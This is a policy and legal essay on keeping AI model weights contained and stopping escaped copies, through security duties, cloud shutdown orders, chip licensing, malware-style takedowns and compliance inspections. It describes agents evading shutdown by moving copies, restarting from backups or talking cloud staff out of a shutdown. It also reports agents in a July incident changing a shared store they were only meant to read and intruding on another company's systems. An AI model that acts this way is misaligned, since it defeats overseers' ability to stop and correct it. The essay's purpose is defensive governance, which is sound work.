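Suppose a developer keeps copies of its weights at 20 sites, including partners' data centres, and each site has a 1% chance of a leak in any year. If leaks at different sites are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If nothing improves, the chance of at least one leak over five years is about 63%.

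Cutting the number of sites from 20 to five reduces the yearly risk to about 5%. Keeping all 20 and reducing the risk at each to 0.25% has almost the same effect. Closing sites may be cheaper, but it could make the service slower for distant customers and more vulnerable to a power failure.

Real sites often use the same software, so they are not fully independent, and a shared flaw could expose all 20 at once. But limiting a leak to one site does little for containment, because a thief needs only one complete copy.

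The calculation also shows why a reasonable-care duty should apply to the developer's whole operation. Each of 20 sites with a 1% yearly risk might look well protected to an inspector, but together they give the developer nearly a one-in-five chance of losing its model in a year.

Model weights are especially vulnerable to leaks when a developer shares them with outsiders. In its 2024 report, RAND counted at least one past leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing news articles about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Both companies had already given copies to selected outsiders when the weights appeared online. A containment duty should therefore require developers to make such recipients protect the weights too.

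### Legal models for things that escape

Courts and legislatures have long dealt with escaping water, animals and germs. Each gives some guidance for model weights, but a digital copy behaves differently from all three.

#### Rylands v Fletcher

In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had a reservoir built above some disused mine shafts. Water burst through the shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable even though he had not been careless himself. Under the resulting rule, someone who brings onto their land something likely to do damage if it escapes keeps it there at their own risk.

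The reasoning applies well to AI developers. They create something potentially dangerous for their own profit, and people who gain nothing from it may be harmed if it escapes. Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm that strangers might otherwise have to bear.

The rule itself would help few victims. Later English decisions limited it to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land, and to damage to other people's land or interests in that land, so a bank could not rely on the rule if an escaped model emptied its accounts.

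The rule also has an exception for the deliberate act of a stranger. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), the Privy Council excused the occupier of a building after an unknown person had blocked a washbasin and left the tap running. The developer in the example would make the same argument about the intelligence service. A legislature that copied the rule in *Rylands* would have to remove this exception expressly if it wanted developers to pay for every theft.

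#### Wild animals

In many legal systems, the keeper of a dangerous animal is strictly liable for the harm it causes. Under the UK's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable even if they took every precaution. The Act has no general exception for the acts of strangers.

The Act also determines who is responsible after an escape. If a tiger gets out, its last keeper remains its keeper until someone else takes possession of it. Applied to AI, this rule would usefully distinguish theft from self-copying. A thief who took the weights would become the new keeper, but if a model copied itself to an unattended server, the developer would remain responsible because nobody else had knowingly taken charge of the copy.

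Strict liability is easier to justify when a model copies itself out of its developer's control than when a state steals it. A developer whose model escapes has built the model, chosen to run it and decided what it could reach, so it has a much weaker excuse than one robbed by a foreign intelligence service. For theft by a state, reasonable care seems the better standard.

The comparison with animals fails in one important respect, because an escaped tiger leaves an empty cage, while copying a model leaves the original file in place and working as before. SecurityWeek notes that advanced attackers can enter a developer's systems, take the weights and leave without altering the original, so the developer might never know about the theft.

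Unlike catching an escaped tiger, recovering a stolen hard drive may not end the danger, because the developer has no way of knowing whether the thief made another copy. A containment law should therefore define an escape as the creation of an unauthorised copy outside the developer's control. If the definition depended on the weights "leaving", a developer could argue that they never left, since the originals would still be in place.

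#### Dangerous pathogens

Germs resemble model weights more closely, because someone can take a few drops from a vial and grow more while the laboratory still has the vial. The law therefore concentrates on preventing escapes rather than only awarding compensation afterward.

US laboratories must register with the federal government before holding the most dangerous pathogens, known as select agents. Staff with access must pass a government security check, and the laboratory must keep an inventory, get approval for transfers and immediately report any theft, loss or release. Laboratories also work at one of four biosafety levels, with stricter containment for more dangerous work.

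Most of this would carry over to AI. The EU Code's register of copies corresponds to the inventory, and RAND's levels resemble the biosafety levels. The duty to report a loss immediately is much stronger than anything in S.B. 53, under which a developer doesn't have to disclose a theft if nobody is hurt.

Regulators of pathogens have some advantages that regulators of AI would not. Laboratory staff usually know which pathogen they are working with and have evidence of how dangerous it is, whereas a developer may discover what a model can do only by running it. An outbreak can also die out as people become immune, and a neglected sample may decay, but a model file on a hard drive remains usable for as long as someone preserves it.

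Pathogen rules are imperfect too. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus infected cattle near Pirbright in England. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from old drains at a laboratory site shared by a research institute and a vaccine company, even though the site was licensed and had expert staff. The case supports inspecting the routine parts of a developer's security as well as its most advanced defences.

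### Objections to a containment duty

#### No security is perfect

RAND lists American intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered serious breaches despite investing heavily in security. A determined state could steal a developer's model weights even if the developer did everything a reasonable law requires.

This is a good objection to strict liability for theft by states, and to any claim that containment makes other measures unnecessary, but a weak one to a duty of reasonable care, which a developer can meet without being able to stop every attack. Many more people can carry out an SL2 attack than an SL5 attack, so stopping the easier thefts still prevents a lot of harm.

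Delaying a theft also helps, because published models quickly catch up with private ones. If better security postpones a theft by a year, the stolen model will probably offer little more than models anyone can download for free, unless it is unusually far ahead.

A company may also be unable to reach the highest level of security, SL5, alone. A proposal published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls for a national programme to reach it, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Governments have counter-intelligence services and can vet people more thoroughly than an employer can. A government that expects a developer to keep out other governments should be prepared to help.

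Perez argues that failure in complex AI systems should be treated as normal, and that the law needs safeguards for when an attempt to stop a system fails. The same reasoning applies to containment, so a developer should have a plan for what to do after a theft, including whom to warn and which keys to change.

#### The cost favours large firms

Good security has large fixed costs. A company with 100 employees needs many of the same guards, specialists and secure servers as one with 10,000, so meeting the duty takes up a larger share of the smaller company's budget. Strict liability would add to this burden if insurers charged new companies more or refused to cover them.

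The laws described above reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers. S.B. 53's framework duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The chairs who led drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have to meet the AI Act's systemic-risk obligations. They also warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, so it will need to rise with the technology.

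But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A new company might train a very capable model before it has sold anything, and the model's weights would be as useful to a thief as a large competitor's. For security, it makes more sense to base an exemption on capability, as the EU Code does when it exempts models weaker than a downloadable one. A small company with a dangerous model would not be exempt, but it could rent a secure data centre instead of building its own. If it could not afford to rent one, the public would have good reason to object to its keeping the model.

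#### Open release

A duty to keep every copy under the developer's control would ban open release, because the developer would break the duty as soon as someone downloaded the weights. Legislators who do not want that ban have to exempt copies that leave with the developer's permission.

The existing instruments all exempt deliberately released weights in some way. The EU Code's security commitments end for a model when its developer publishes or securely deletes the weights, and S.B. 53 covers only unreleased weights. S.B. 1047 required protection against unauthorised access, which leaves out deliberate release, just as its shutdown duty left out open models. The practical reason, according to RAND, is that securing particular copies of a model has no value after the model is published.

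An exemption for published weights should apply only if the developer approved the release before the copy left its control. An employee who publishes the weights without approval should not count as the developer. Without the timing requirement, a company that had lost its weights could publish them a week later and claim that its security duty had ended. Giving the weights to selected partners should not end the duty either, because weights shared this way can leak, as LLaMA's and Mistral's did.

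With the exemption, neither duty covers copies whose release the developer permitted. The developer does not have to prevent a release it has permitted, and it does not have to shut the copies down later, when it no longer controls them. Nearly all known outside copies were released with permission, so a containment duty with this exemption would have prevented almost none of them.

Pathogen law has no comparable gap, because a laboratory cannot avoid containment rules by deliberately mailing samples of a dangerous virus to anyone who asks. Unlike mailing out a virus, publishing weights has large benefits. Researchers can examine the model, companies can adapt it, and users can run it without sending their data to the developer or depending on its prices. Most released models have also not been dangerous enough to justify giving up those benefits.

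A separate rule on release could deal with the exceptions. S.B. 1047 would have prohibited a developer from making a covered model publicly available if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The RAISE bill originally had a similar restriction, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Such a rule applies before release, when the developer can still test the model and keep the weights private if the results are bad.

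The rule could exempt models that are clearly weaker than those already available for download, because releasing them adds little danger. With more capable models, a developer that wrongly keeps one private can correct the mistake by publishing it later, but it cannot take back a model it should not have published. This favours caution with the few models at the frontier, though not a general ban.

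Even a careful test before release can miss something, because somebody may later fine-tune the model in a way its developer did not anticipate, or combine it with tools that did not exist when it was tested. By then, stopping a dangerous copy depends on whoever is running it, or on the company whose computers it uses.

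## Stopping escaped copies through cloud providers, chip makers and courts

A copy that has left its developer's control still runs on a computer, and whoever owns that computer can normally shut the copy down. In the earlier example of five escaped copies, the share that people removed each day determined whether the copies multiplied or died out. A developer has little influence over that share, while cloud companies, courts and perhaps chip makers have much more.

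### Six places to interrupt an agent

Perez lists six sites where someone can interrupt a running AI agent. He assumes an ordinary deployment, in which the developer hosts the model and a customer runs the agent program. If the model is an escaped copy, other people control some of those sites instead.

| Site | Who usually controls it | Who controls it for an escaped copy | What survives a stop there |
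|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The developer | Whoever runs the copy, if anyone does | Instructions already sent |
| The agent's connections to tools and services | The customer | The companies that provide the services | The agent program, which may try another service |
| The server running the agent program | The customer or a cloud company | The copy's holder, a cloud company or the owner of a hacked machine | The model, and any backup of the program |
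| The servers running the model | The developer | The copy's holder, a cloud company or the owner of a hacked machine | The agent program and any stored weights |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | The same, if the chips have a built-in control | Copies on other chips |
| The power supply | The electricity company or data centre | The same, once somebody finds the building | Stored weights and everything the agent has already done |

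The developer normally controls the model's output and the servers that run it, but it loses control of both when a copy escapes. Nobody needs the developer's permission to act at the other four sites.

In July, OpenAI's agents used a site that is not on the list. According to Perez, they communicated through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not change. Closing the store would have cut the agents off from one another but left each of them running.

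Suppose an escaped copy of a model runs on a server with 16 GPUs rented from one company. The agent program that calls the model runs on a small server from a second company and pays the rent by doing jobs on a freelance website. If the website closes the agent's account, the copy loses its income but can keep running until the rent is due, and the closure warns the agent. If the second company switches off the small server, a backup of the agent program can start calling the model from somewhere else. If the first company switches off the GPUs, the agent program can look for another server and load a stored copy of the weights.

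The best response is to copy the disks secretly and then halt the agent at all three sites at once. The disks may show where the agent has put other copies of itself, and cutting the power first could destroy that evidence. But the three companies would have to agree on a time, and Perez found no law that provides for a simultaneous halt at several sites.

### Emergency orders to infrastructure companies

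Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account, and their contracts usually allow this for illegal activity. A company may still hesitate if the evidence is incomplete and a mistaken shutdown could lead to a lawsuit. Perez proposes a law that would let a supervising agency order infrastructure companies to interrupt specified activity by AI agents when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. The orders could go to compute providers, services that host models and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools.

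An order would have to identify the activity, give reasons and disrupt other customers as little as possible. It would expire after a short period fixed by law unless the agency showed again that the order was necessary. It would also have to set conditions for resuming service and name the person who may certify that the company has met those conditions. Anyone affected could obtain a prompt review.

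The AI Kill Switch Act has a review procedure, but Perez points out that its orders have no time limit and set no conditions for resuming operation. The orders also go to the company that operates the technology. Under his proposal, an agency could instead order a data centre to shut down a stolen copy running there.

An emergency order that expires suits a faulty commercial service better than a stolen copy. A hospital's scheduling agent should resume running once it is repaired, but nobody has a right to resume running stolen weights. If an order lasted 14 days and the agency missed the renewal date, the cloud company might have to give the thief access to the server again. To avoid this, a legislature could limit the emergency order to freezing the server and require the agency to ask a court for permanent deletion before the order expired. A thief who wanted to object would have to appear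 in court.

Requiring imminent harm could also delay an order against a stolen copy. A copy that is writing product descriptions has not hurt anyone, and its holder could argue that no harm is imminent, but the holder could put it to a much worse use a minute later. For the most capable models, the law should treat running stolen weights as enough reason for an order.

Perez wants everyone who would have to help stop an AI system to be bound by an interruption plan before the system is deployed. A developer can make such a plan with its partners and customers, but not with an unknown company whose servers a copy may reach. A general duty on large compute providers would help more. Each provider could be required to keep staff on call who can freeze a server at any hour, and to practise doing so.

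Criminals could also forge stop orders to shut down a competitor or a hospital. Perez therefore argues that the recipient must be able to verify who sent the order and whether the sender has the authority to give it, using a system that the agent cannot influence. This check takes time, so the agency and the main providers should set it up in advance.

### California's clause on computing clusters

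S.B. 1047 came closer than most proposals to placing a shutdown duty on infrastructure companies. The California Legislature's final text would have required the operator of a computing cluster to be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". The word "operate" matters because an escaped copy can do harm without further training.

But the clause had two thresholds that would have excluded almost every escaped copy. A group of connected machines counted as a cluster only if it could perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A common data-centre GPU performs roughly 10^15, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them, or fewer if they were faster. The duty also began only when a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model. At full speed, the 13 GPUs that can run a one-terabyte model would take over 240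 years to perform 10^26 operations.

The clause was therefore aimed at customers that train large models. It could have covered an escaped copy that broke into such a customer's machines, but even that is doubtful, because "under the customer's control" could describe either the machines or the models. If it describes the machines, the operator needed to be able to shut them down, but if it describes the models, the clause would not have covered a copy that the customer did not control.

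The bill also did not specify when an operator had to use its shutdown capability. An operator that had the capability but ignored an obvious escape might have complied with this clause. The maximum penalty for a first violation of the cluster rules was $50,000, while a covered model cost more than $100 million to train. The rules did not apply to government-run clusters, because the bill's definition of a person included only nongovernmental bodies.

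Other parts of the cluster rules would have helped in a search for copies. Operators had to record each customer's identity, means of payment, business purpose and internet addresses, and give the attorney general relevant records on request. A thief could have supplied false details, but payment records and internet addresses are often good leads. A legislature could apply these record-keeping rules to smaller customers without requiring providers to judge what each customer is running.

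#### What a provider would have to recognise

Suppose a legislature removed the thresholds and required every compute provider to shut down escaped copies. A new customer then rents a server with 16 GPUs. The provider's engineers might guess from the server's electricity use and traffic pattern that the customer is running a language model, but many companies legally run published models on rented servers.

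The provider's engineers would next have to identify the model the customer is running. They might need to inspect the customer's files or memory, which the customer may have encrypted, and a provider that routinely did this would lose business. Even a correct identification would not show that the copy had escaped, because one of the developer's partners could be running the same weights under a contract. Only the developer could say whether this customer had permission. The provider would then still have to find any other accounts the copy was using.

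Barnett describes two ways to monitor inference if a catastrophically dangerous model already exists. Inspectors could look for prohibited uses, such as work on biological weapons, or verify that chips run only approved models. Either method would have to cover even small clusters. Checking for approved models is the clearer test, but it would be a heavy burden on open models, because a hobbyist who briefly fine-tuned one might need permission to run the result.

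An automatic detector would make many mistakes because escaped copies are rare. Suppose a large provider has 100,000 customers with enough GPUs to run the model, and five of them are running an escaped copy. A detector that catches 90% of escaped copies and wrongly flags 1% of the other customers would flag four or five of the right accounts and about 1,000 wrong ones.

A provider should not shut down accounts on evidence this weak. It could use the list to decide where to look more closely, but a specific tip would help far more. If the developer reported that the weights left its network on Tuesday for a particular internet address, the provider that owned the address could check one account instead of 1,000. A provider's duty should therefore begin when it receives credible notice or discovers the copy itself. This duty would miss copies that nobody reports or discovers, but a broader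 one would mainly shut down the accounts of innocent customers.

### Chips that need a licence to keep running

A government could try to stop escaped copies without searching for them, by making the hardware they need shut down unless it is authorised to run. Perez cites a 2024 proposal by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to add a security module to AI chips that would let a chip work only while it held a current licence key. A later proposal would use the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, to require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator.

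A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a security module that is hard to tamper with.
2. The licensing body issues a digitally signed licence that names the chip and an expiry date.
3. The module checks the signature and the date, and allows the chip to run.
4. If no new licence arrives before the expiry date, the module stops the chip.

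Licensing stops an AI system unless somebody approves its continued operation, whereas an ordinary shutdown duty lets it run until somebody orders it to stop. If a thief is running a model on smuggled chips in a hidden building, the authorities can refuse to renew the licence of any chip whose owner cannot account for it, without having to find the building.

A renewable chip licence applies to the chip, whatever model it runs. A thief who rents GPUs from a reputable cloud company would be using properly licensed hardware, and the company would have no reason to expect trouble renewing the licence. Licensing is therefore most useful against people who own their hardware and hide it. Stopping a copy on rented hardware still requires someone to detect it.

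Licensing also takes time to stop a chip. If the authorities refuse to renew a 30-day licence, the chip runs for another 15 days on average. A one-day licence would stop it much sooner, but a failure at the licensing body could then shut down data centres around the world within a day.

#### Existing and unlicensed hardware

Chips made without the module would be unaffected unless the manufacturer could add a reliable control through an update and persuade owners to install it. Their share of the world's computing power would gradually shrink, but an escaped copy needs a certain number of chips, whatever their share. If a million older GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each remained in use, they could run nearly 77,000 copies of a one-terabyte model.

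According to Barnett, most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and very few factories make the most advanced chips. This makes new chips much easier to control than those already sold. Smuggled chips may have no records, and governments that expect restrictions might stockpile unmonitored hardware. Engineers might also find a way around the module. The system would not cover small models if they could run on ordinary household devices.

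Export controls are a weaker substitute. As Perez notes, they restrict who can acquire advanced chips, not how somebody uses the chips afterwards.

#### Who decides on renewal

Whoever controls licence renewal could shut down a hospital's computers as easily as a thief's. A manufacturer might use that power against a customer in a commercial dispute, or a government against another country. Foreign buyers would have good reason to avoid chips that US officials could disable, and a competing manufacturer could sell them chips without the module. Criminals who stole the key that signs the licences could keep their own chips running indefinitely.

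Perez accepts that the value of licensing depends on who decides on renewal and on what evidence. One safeguard would be to divide the signing key among several independent bodies, so that no single government or company could refuse renewal. Another would be to renew automatically unless the licensing body had a specific reason to refuse. This would protect honest owners but lose much of the benefit of licensing, because a chip would again keep running until somebody objected. Renewal should probably depend on a simple check that the chip is where its owner says it is, which would catch many smuggled chips without giving officials a say over ordinary computing.

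### Precedents from malicious software

For decades, authorities and companies have removed harmful programs from other people's computers, sometimes through voluntary cooperation and sometimes through court orders.

#### The coalition against Conficker

The Conficker worm began to spread in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows and infected millions of computers. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of domain names and tried to contact some of them for instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one of those names to take command of the machines. Security researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, so defenders could register or block the names first.

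The first versions produced 250 names a day, which a small group could handle. A later version produced 50,000 a day across more than 100 national and general domains, so the defenders needed help from registries around the world. Perez describes a coalition of antivirus companies, domain registries, registrars and service providers that the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers convened. One participant said the coalition could not force its members to do anything "because they'd quit".

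The coalition got a few dozen organisations to block domain names, which largely prevented the worm's authors from using it, although one version did receive an update. The coalition was much less successful at cleaning the infected computers, which required millions of owners to repair their own machines. Millions of these computers still carried the worm in 2011.

Perez considers voluntary cooperation too precarious for AI agents, partly because international governance of AI is fragmented. This is a reasonable objection, but the response to Conficker shows that volunteers can organise worldwide before any legislature acts. The best arrangement would keep the volunteer coalition and give a public authority the power to deal with companies that refuse to help.

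#### Court-authorised removal

US authorities have gone further and used court orders to send commands to infected private computers, usually without asking each owner first.

| Operation | Scale | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Over two million computers worldwide | A civil restraining order and seizure warrants | Contacts from infected US machines fell by almost 90% in under two weeks |
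| Microsoft Exchange web shells, 2021 | Hundreds of US computers | A search and seizure warrant | The FBI removed the intruders' access tools but did not repair the underlying flaw |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Over 700,000 computers worldwide, including over 200,000 in the US | Search and seizure warrants | The FBI sent an uninstaller, but criminals were distributing a new version within months |
| PlugX, completed in 2025 | About 4,250 US computers | Nine warrants | The FBI used the program's own command to delete it |

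Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let a judge issue warrants for remote access to computers outside the judge's district if somebody has used technology to conceal where the computers are, or if the investigation concerns damaged computers in at least five districts.

An authority could use the first for an escaped copy whose location somebody had hidden. The second would fit a model that had hacked into many machines, but not a copy on a server the model had rented and paid for. Ordering the cloud company to stop that server would be simpler, because nobody would have to break into it.

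Courts supervised these operations, and the warrants limited what the FBI could do. But the machines' owners often learned about the operation only afterwards, and a badly designed command could have damaged the machines. A removal order for AI weights should require the authorities to test their method first, notify the owner and leave unrelated files alone.

#### How model weights differ

A large model is easier to remove than an ordinary worm because fewer computers can run it. Conficker could run on almost any Windows computer, while a one-terabyte model needs data-centre hardware. The authorities would therefore deal mostly with cloud companies and other large organisations, which are easy to contact and have their own engineers. Removing a small model from household devices would be much more like the operation against Conficker.

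In the Coreflood, Qakbot and PlugX operations, the authorities took over the channel criminals used to control the malware, or used a command already built into it. A model's weights have no such channel or command. The agent program around them might have one, but whoever holds the copy can replace that program. The authorities would usually have to stop the server the copy runs on.

An agent might also react to attempts to shut it down. An ordinary worm follows its programmed instructions, but a capable agent could notice that one of its servers had stopped and move its other copies and backups, or persuade a cloud company's support staff that the shutdown was a mistake. Removing copies one at a time would give it the most opportunity to do this. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested text that defenders could place on websites to make a malicious agent stop, but the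 text worked unevenly and also disrupted harmless agents.

A US court warrant gives the FBI no authority over a company in another country. The French authorities helped with PlugX, and similar cooperation could work for an escaped copy that threatened both countries. A government that had stolen the weights itself would refuse. Other countries could block traffic to and from the server, but the copy would keep running and might find another route.

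Released copies raise a separate legal problem because people who downloaded the published weights had the developer's permission, whereas malicious software is usually on a computer without the owner's consent. A court would need another legal basis to order their removal, such as a crime committed with the copy or a new law against possessing that model. Removing them from every computer would also be far more intrusive than any of the operations above.

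### Measures of last resort

If copies spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe, a government might consider measures that do not require finding each one. Vermeer (2025) assesses three such measures in the RAND report *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He chose measures that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect, and left out local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre.

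One way to stop escaped copies is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with strong pulses, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse inside about tenfold, and many data centres might have similar protection.

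The pulses could destroy electricity networks people need to survive and fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate. If the authorities knew where the copies were, they could cut power to those sites with far less damage. Vermeer concludes that the pulses may not be a viable option.

Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to disable the servers at the top of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. American organisations run nine of the 12 sets of these servers. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an agent could keep using numerical addresses it had stored. Governments could also try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic, but many of those companies are outside the United States.

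Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. Networks pass traffic to one another at more than 1,500 exchange points. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest, along with important undersea cables, could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain.

Shutting down the internet would make it hard for copies to spread, but existing copies could keep running. It would also interrupt banking, emergency services and industry. In the earlier formula, it would lower *b*, the rate at which copies make new ones, and probably also *r*, the rate at which people remove them, because defenders would have to search without the internet. It would help only if it slowed the copies much more than it slowed the defenders.

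Vermeer also considers specialised AI tools. Some would spread from machine to machine and occupy the processors the rogue AI needed, while others would find and delete it. These tools could be more selective than a nuclear weapon or an internet shutdown, but nobody knows whether they would work against a capable opponent. They would also run on other people's computers and could get out of control.

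None of the three is a dependable fallback for a failed shutdown order. Vermeer recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and preventing such an AI from spreading. Governments can at least practise their response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as senior US national security officials and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

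### What the developer could still owe

A developer cannot switch off an escaped copy, but it knows more about the model than anyone else. A law could require it to help those who can act against the copy, and it could still comply after losing control of the weights.

The developer's most urgent duty would be to give notice. S.B. 1047 would have required a report to the attorney general within 72 hours, but it did not require anyone to pass the warning to compute providers or likely victims. Perez similarly objects that the reporting rules in California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not specify what officials should do with a report. A better rule would require the developer to alert a public authority within hours of a suspected escape, and the authority to alert the main compute providers. The first warning should be confidential, because a public announcement could prompt the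 thief to move the copy.

The developer should also supply data that helps providers recognise the model and tell escaped copies from authorised ones. It has to prepare some of this data before an escape. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, before releasing a covered model or putting it to use, to ensure that others could reliably attribute actions to the model that took them. The developer could add the internet addresses the weights were sent to, a list of partners allowed to run the model, and the hardware the model needs.

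Searchers will need the developer's engineers as well as data. The engineers could interpret logs, predict how an agent might react to losing a server, and test a removal plan on a controlled, isolated copy. In July, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only some days later. A victim may therefore need the developer's help to learn what is attacking it, which is a good reason to require this cooperation from the first day. The duty should not extend to breaking into strangers' computers, and the developer's staff should work under the public authority's direction.

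US law on oil spills offers a useful model for assigning the cost of stopping escaped copies. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the company responsible for a ship or facility that spills oil must generally pay for the removal, even if it was not careless. The Act caps the company's liability in many cases and gives it a limited defence if an unrelated party caused the spill. But the company loses these protections if it fails to report a spill it knows about or refuses reasonable help to the officials in charge.

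Legislators could treat developers the same way. A company that promptly reported a theft and helped with the search would pay removal costs up to a fixed limit, while one that hid the theft would pay without limit. This would partly offset a developer's incentive to stay silent to avoid a shutdown. The costs should include cloud companies' engineering time and compensation for customers whose servers they stopped by mistake.

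An escaped copy may survive for years, so finding and stopping it could cost more than a small developer can pay. The United States finances an oil spill fund largely through a tax on oil, and the fund can pay for cleanup when the responsible company cannot. A small charge on the largest AI developers could finance a similar fund, which would also pay for searches when nobody yet knows whose model escaped.

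## How compliance could be verified

After a shutdown order, a developer might claim that it has stopped every copy it controls, that it took the required precautions against escape, and that no copy exists outside its control. An inspector can test the first two claims by examining the developer's machines and records, but this can't prove that no outside copy exists, because such a copy would be on somebody else's machine.

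One of these claims can be true while another is false. A developer with excellent security may still be running the model on a forgotten server, and a developer that has stopped all its copies may have lost control of one a year earlier. Inspectors should therefore specify which claim their findings support.

### Checking that every controlled copy has stopped

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to verify compliance after a company confirms that it has carried out an emergency order. The Secretary would have to do this through "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Telemetry is data that machines automatically report about their operation, such as how busy their processors are. The Secretary could also subpoena documents, take testimony under oath and fine the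 company up to $20 million for each day it violated the order. The EU AI Act has no equivalent procedure, and Perez found that none of its notification duties requires anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

The audit takes place only after an order, so it would not reveal a faulty off switch before an emergency. DHS could try to address this in its rules on shutdown capability by requiring companies to keep an inventory of copies and practise stopping them.

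An inventory should list every copy, including backups, saved versions from training and derivatives on the developer's servers, and name the machine each is on, the person responsible and the way to stop it. But an inspector who relies on this inventory will find only the copies the developer knows about. The inspector should also compile a separate list of machines from chip purchases, cloud companies' invoices and network records, and ask the developer to explain any machine missing from the inventory. A comparison like this might have helped OpenAI find its last research checkpoint before 29 July.

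In a shutdown drill, the inspector chooses the time and tells the developer to stop a model. Testers keep sending requests through customer accounts, partners' services and the developer's internal tools, and record when each one stops responding. The drill might reveal an expired password, a partner that does not answer its emergency line, or software that automatically restarts stopped servers.

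Stopping a popular model for an hour would disrupt many businesses, so most shutdown drills would probably cover one region at a time. A regional drill can give false confidence, because it doesn't show that the developer can stop every region at once. The developer could run a full drill before releasing a model, when no customers depend on it yet. Even a full drill would miss any copies that nobody remembered to include.

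Server records can help confirm a shutdown, because the model's processor activity and answered requests should both fall to zero. Records from a cloud or electricity company are harder for the developer to falsify, but they may not be detailed enough to reveal one remaining copy. A one-terabyte model running on 13 GPUs would use roughly 17 kilowatts, including the supporting equipment. At a data centre that uses 100 megawatts, that is 0.017% of the total, too little to notice on an electricity bill.

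#### Random checks and hidden copies

Inspectors can also visit the data centres and examine machines. Random checks are an efficient way to find a widespread failure. If 500 of a developer's 10,000 servers are still running the model, an inspector who examines 60 servers at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that is running it.

A single hidden copy is much harder to find. If it is stored on one of the 10,000 servers, an inspector who examines 90% of them at random will miss it one time in ten. If five copies are hidden on different servers, the chance of finding all five is about 59%.

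These calculations assume that every server is on the inspector's list. The inspector cannot examine an unlisted machine. If there is a 20% chance that a single hidden copy is on an unlisted machine, examining 90% of the listed machines leaves a 28% chance of missing it. Examining the rest reduces this only to 20%, so the inspector should look for unlisted machines instead.

For agreements between rival states, Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, each state could power off or disconnect its AI chips and let the other's inspectors check them. Confirming that a chip has no power is easier than working out what a running chip is doing. But shutting down the chips stops every other model that uses them, and it misses any chips a state has hidden.

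#### Stopped copies that still exist

The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company under an emergency order to preserve the model's weights, so an inspector should expect to find them even after a complete shutdown. The inspector has to establish that no machine is running them and that nobody can restart them without permission.

The bill does not specify how many copies the company should preserve or where it should keep them. A company could keep every backup and claim they are all evidence, which would make the model easy to restart and give thieves more copies to steal. DHS could instead require one sealed, encrypted copy of each version involved in the incident. If the company and the department each held part of the key, neither could restart the model alone. Before the company deletes anything, investigators should record where the other copies are stored and save the logs from the machines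 that hold them.

A company could restart a model the day after an inspector leaves, so telemetry should continue until the order ends. Even with telemetry, the company may discover a copy it had overlooked. The bill excuses a minor violation, or a technical defect that causes a violation, if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This encourages companies to fix mistakes but gives a company with a poor inventory more time, because the 30 days start only when it finds the copy.

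### Checking the precautions against escape

An inspector checking a containment duty needs to know whether the developer adopted the precautions and whether they worked. Four kinds of evidence can help.

| Evidence | Who should produce it | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | The developer, with a copy its administrators cannot alter | Which account opened the weights, and when | An intruder may have used a stolen account or changed the original log |
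| Security audit | An independent firm | Whether the precautions were in place during the audit | The developer may have prepared for the visit or limited its scope |
| Simulated attack | An outside team of hackers | A way to steal the weights | The team may have failed because it lacked time or skill |
| Records of outgoing data | Separate network equipment | How much data left, and where it went | A slow theft may resemble ordinary traffic, and a stolen hard drive leaves no network record |

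Records of outgoing data are most useful when they identify each destination. If a developer normally sends out 50 terabytes a day, a thief who copies a one-terabyte model over 90 days adds only about 0.02% to that total. But a server that belongs to no customer or partner and receives 11 gigabytes every day should attract attention.

A successful simulated attack proves that the developer has a weakness, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the weights are secure. A team with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt will fail all of its first five attempts about a third of the time. To test whether staff would notice a theft without putting the real weights at risk, the developer could put a dummy file of the same size on a protected server and ask the team to smuggle it out.

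The evidence also has to cover the time when the weights were taken. If a thief took them in March, passing an audit in September does not show that the precautions were in place in March. Access logs from March might show this, if the developer kept them.

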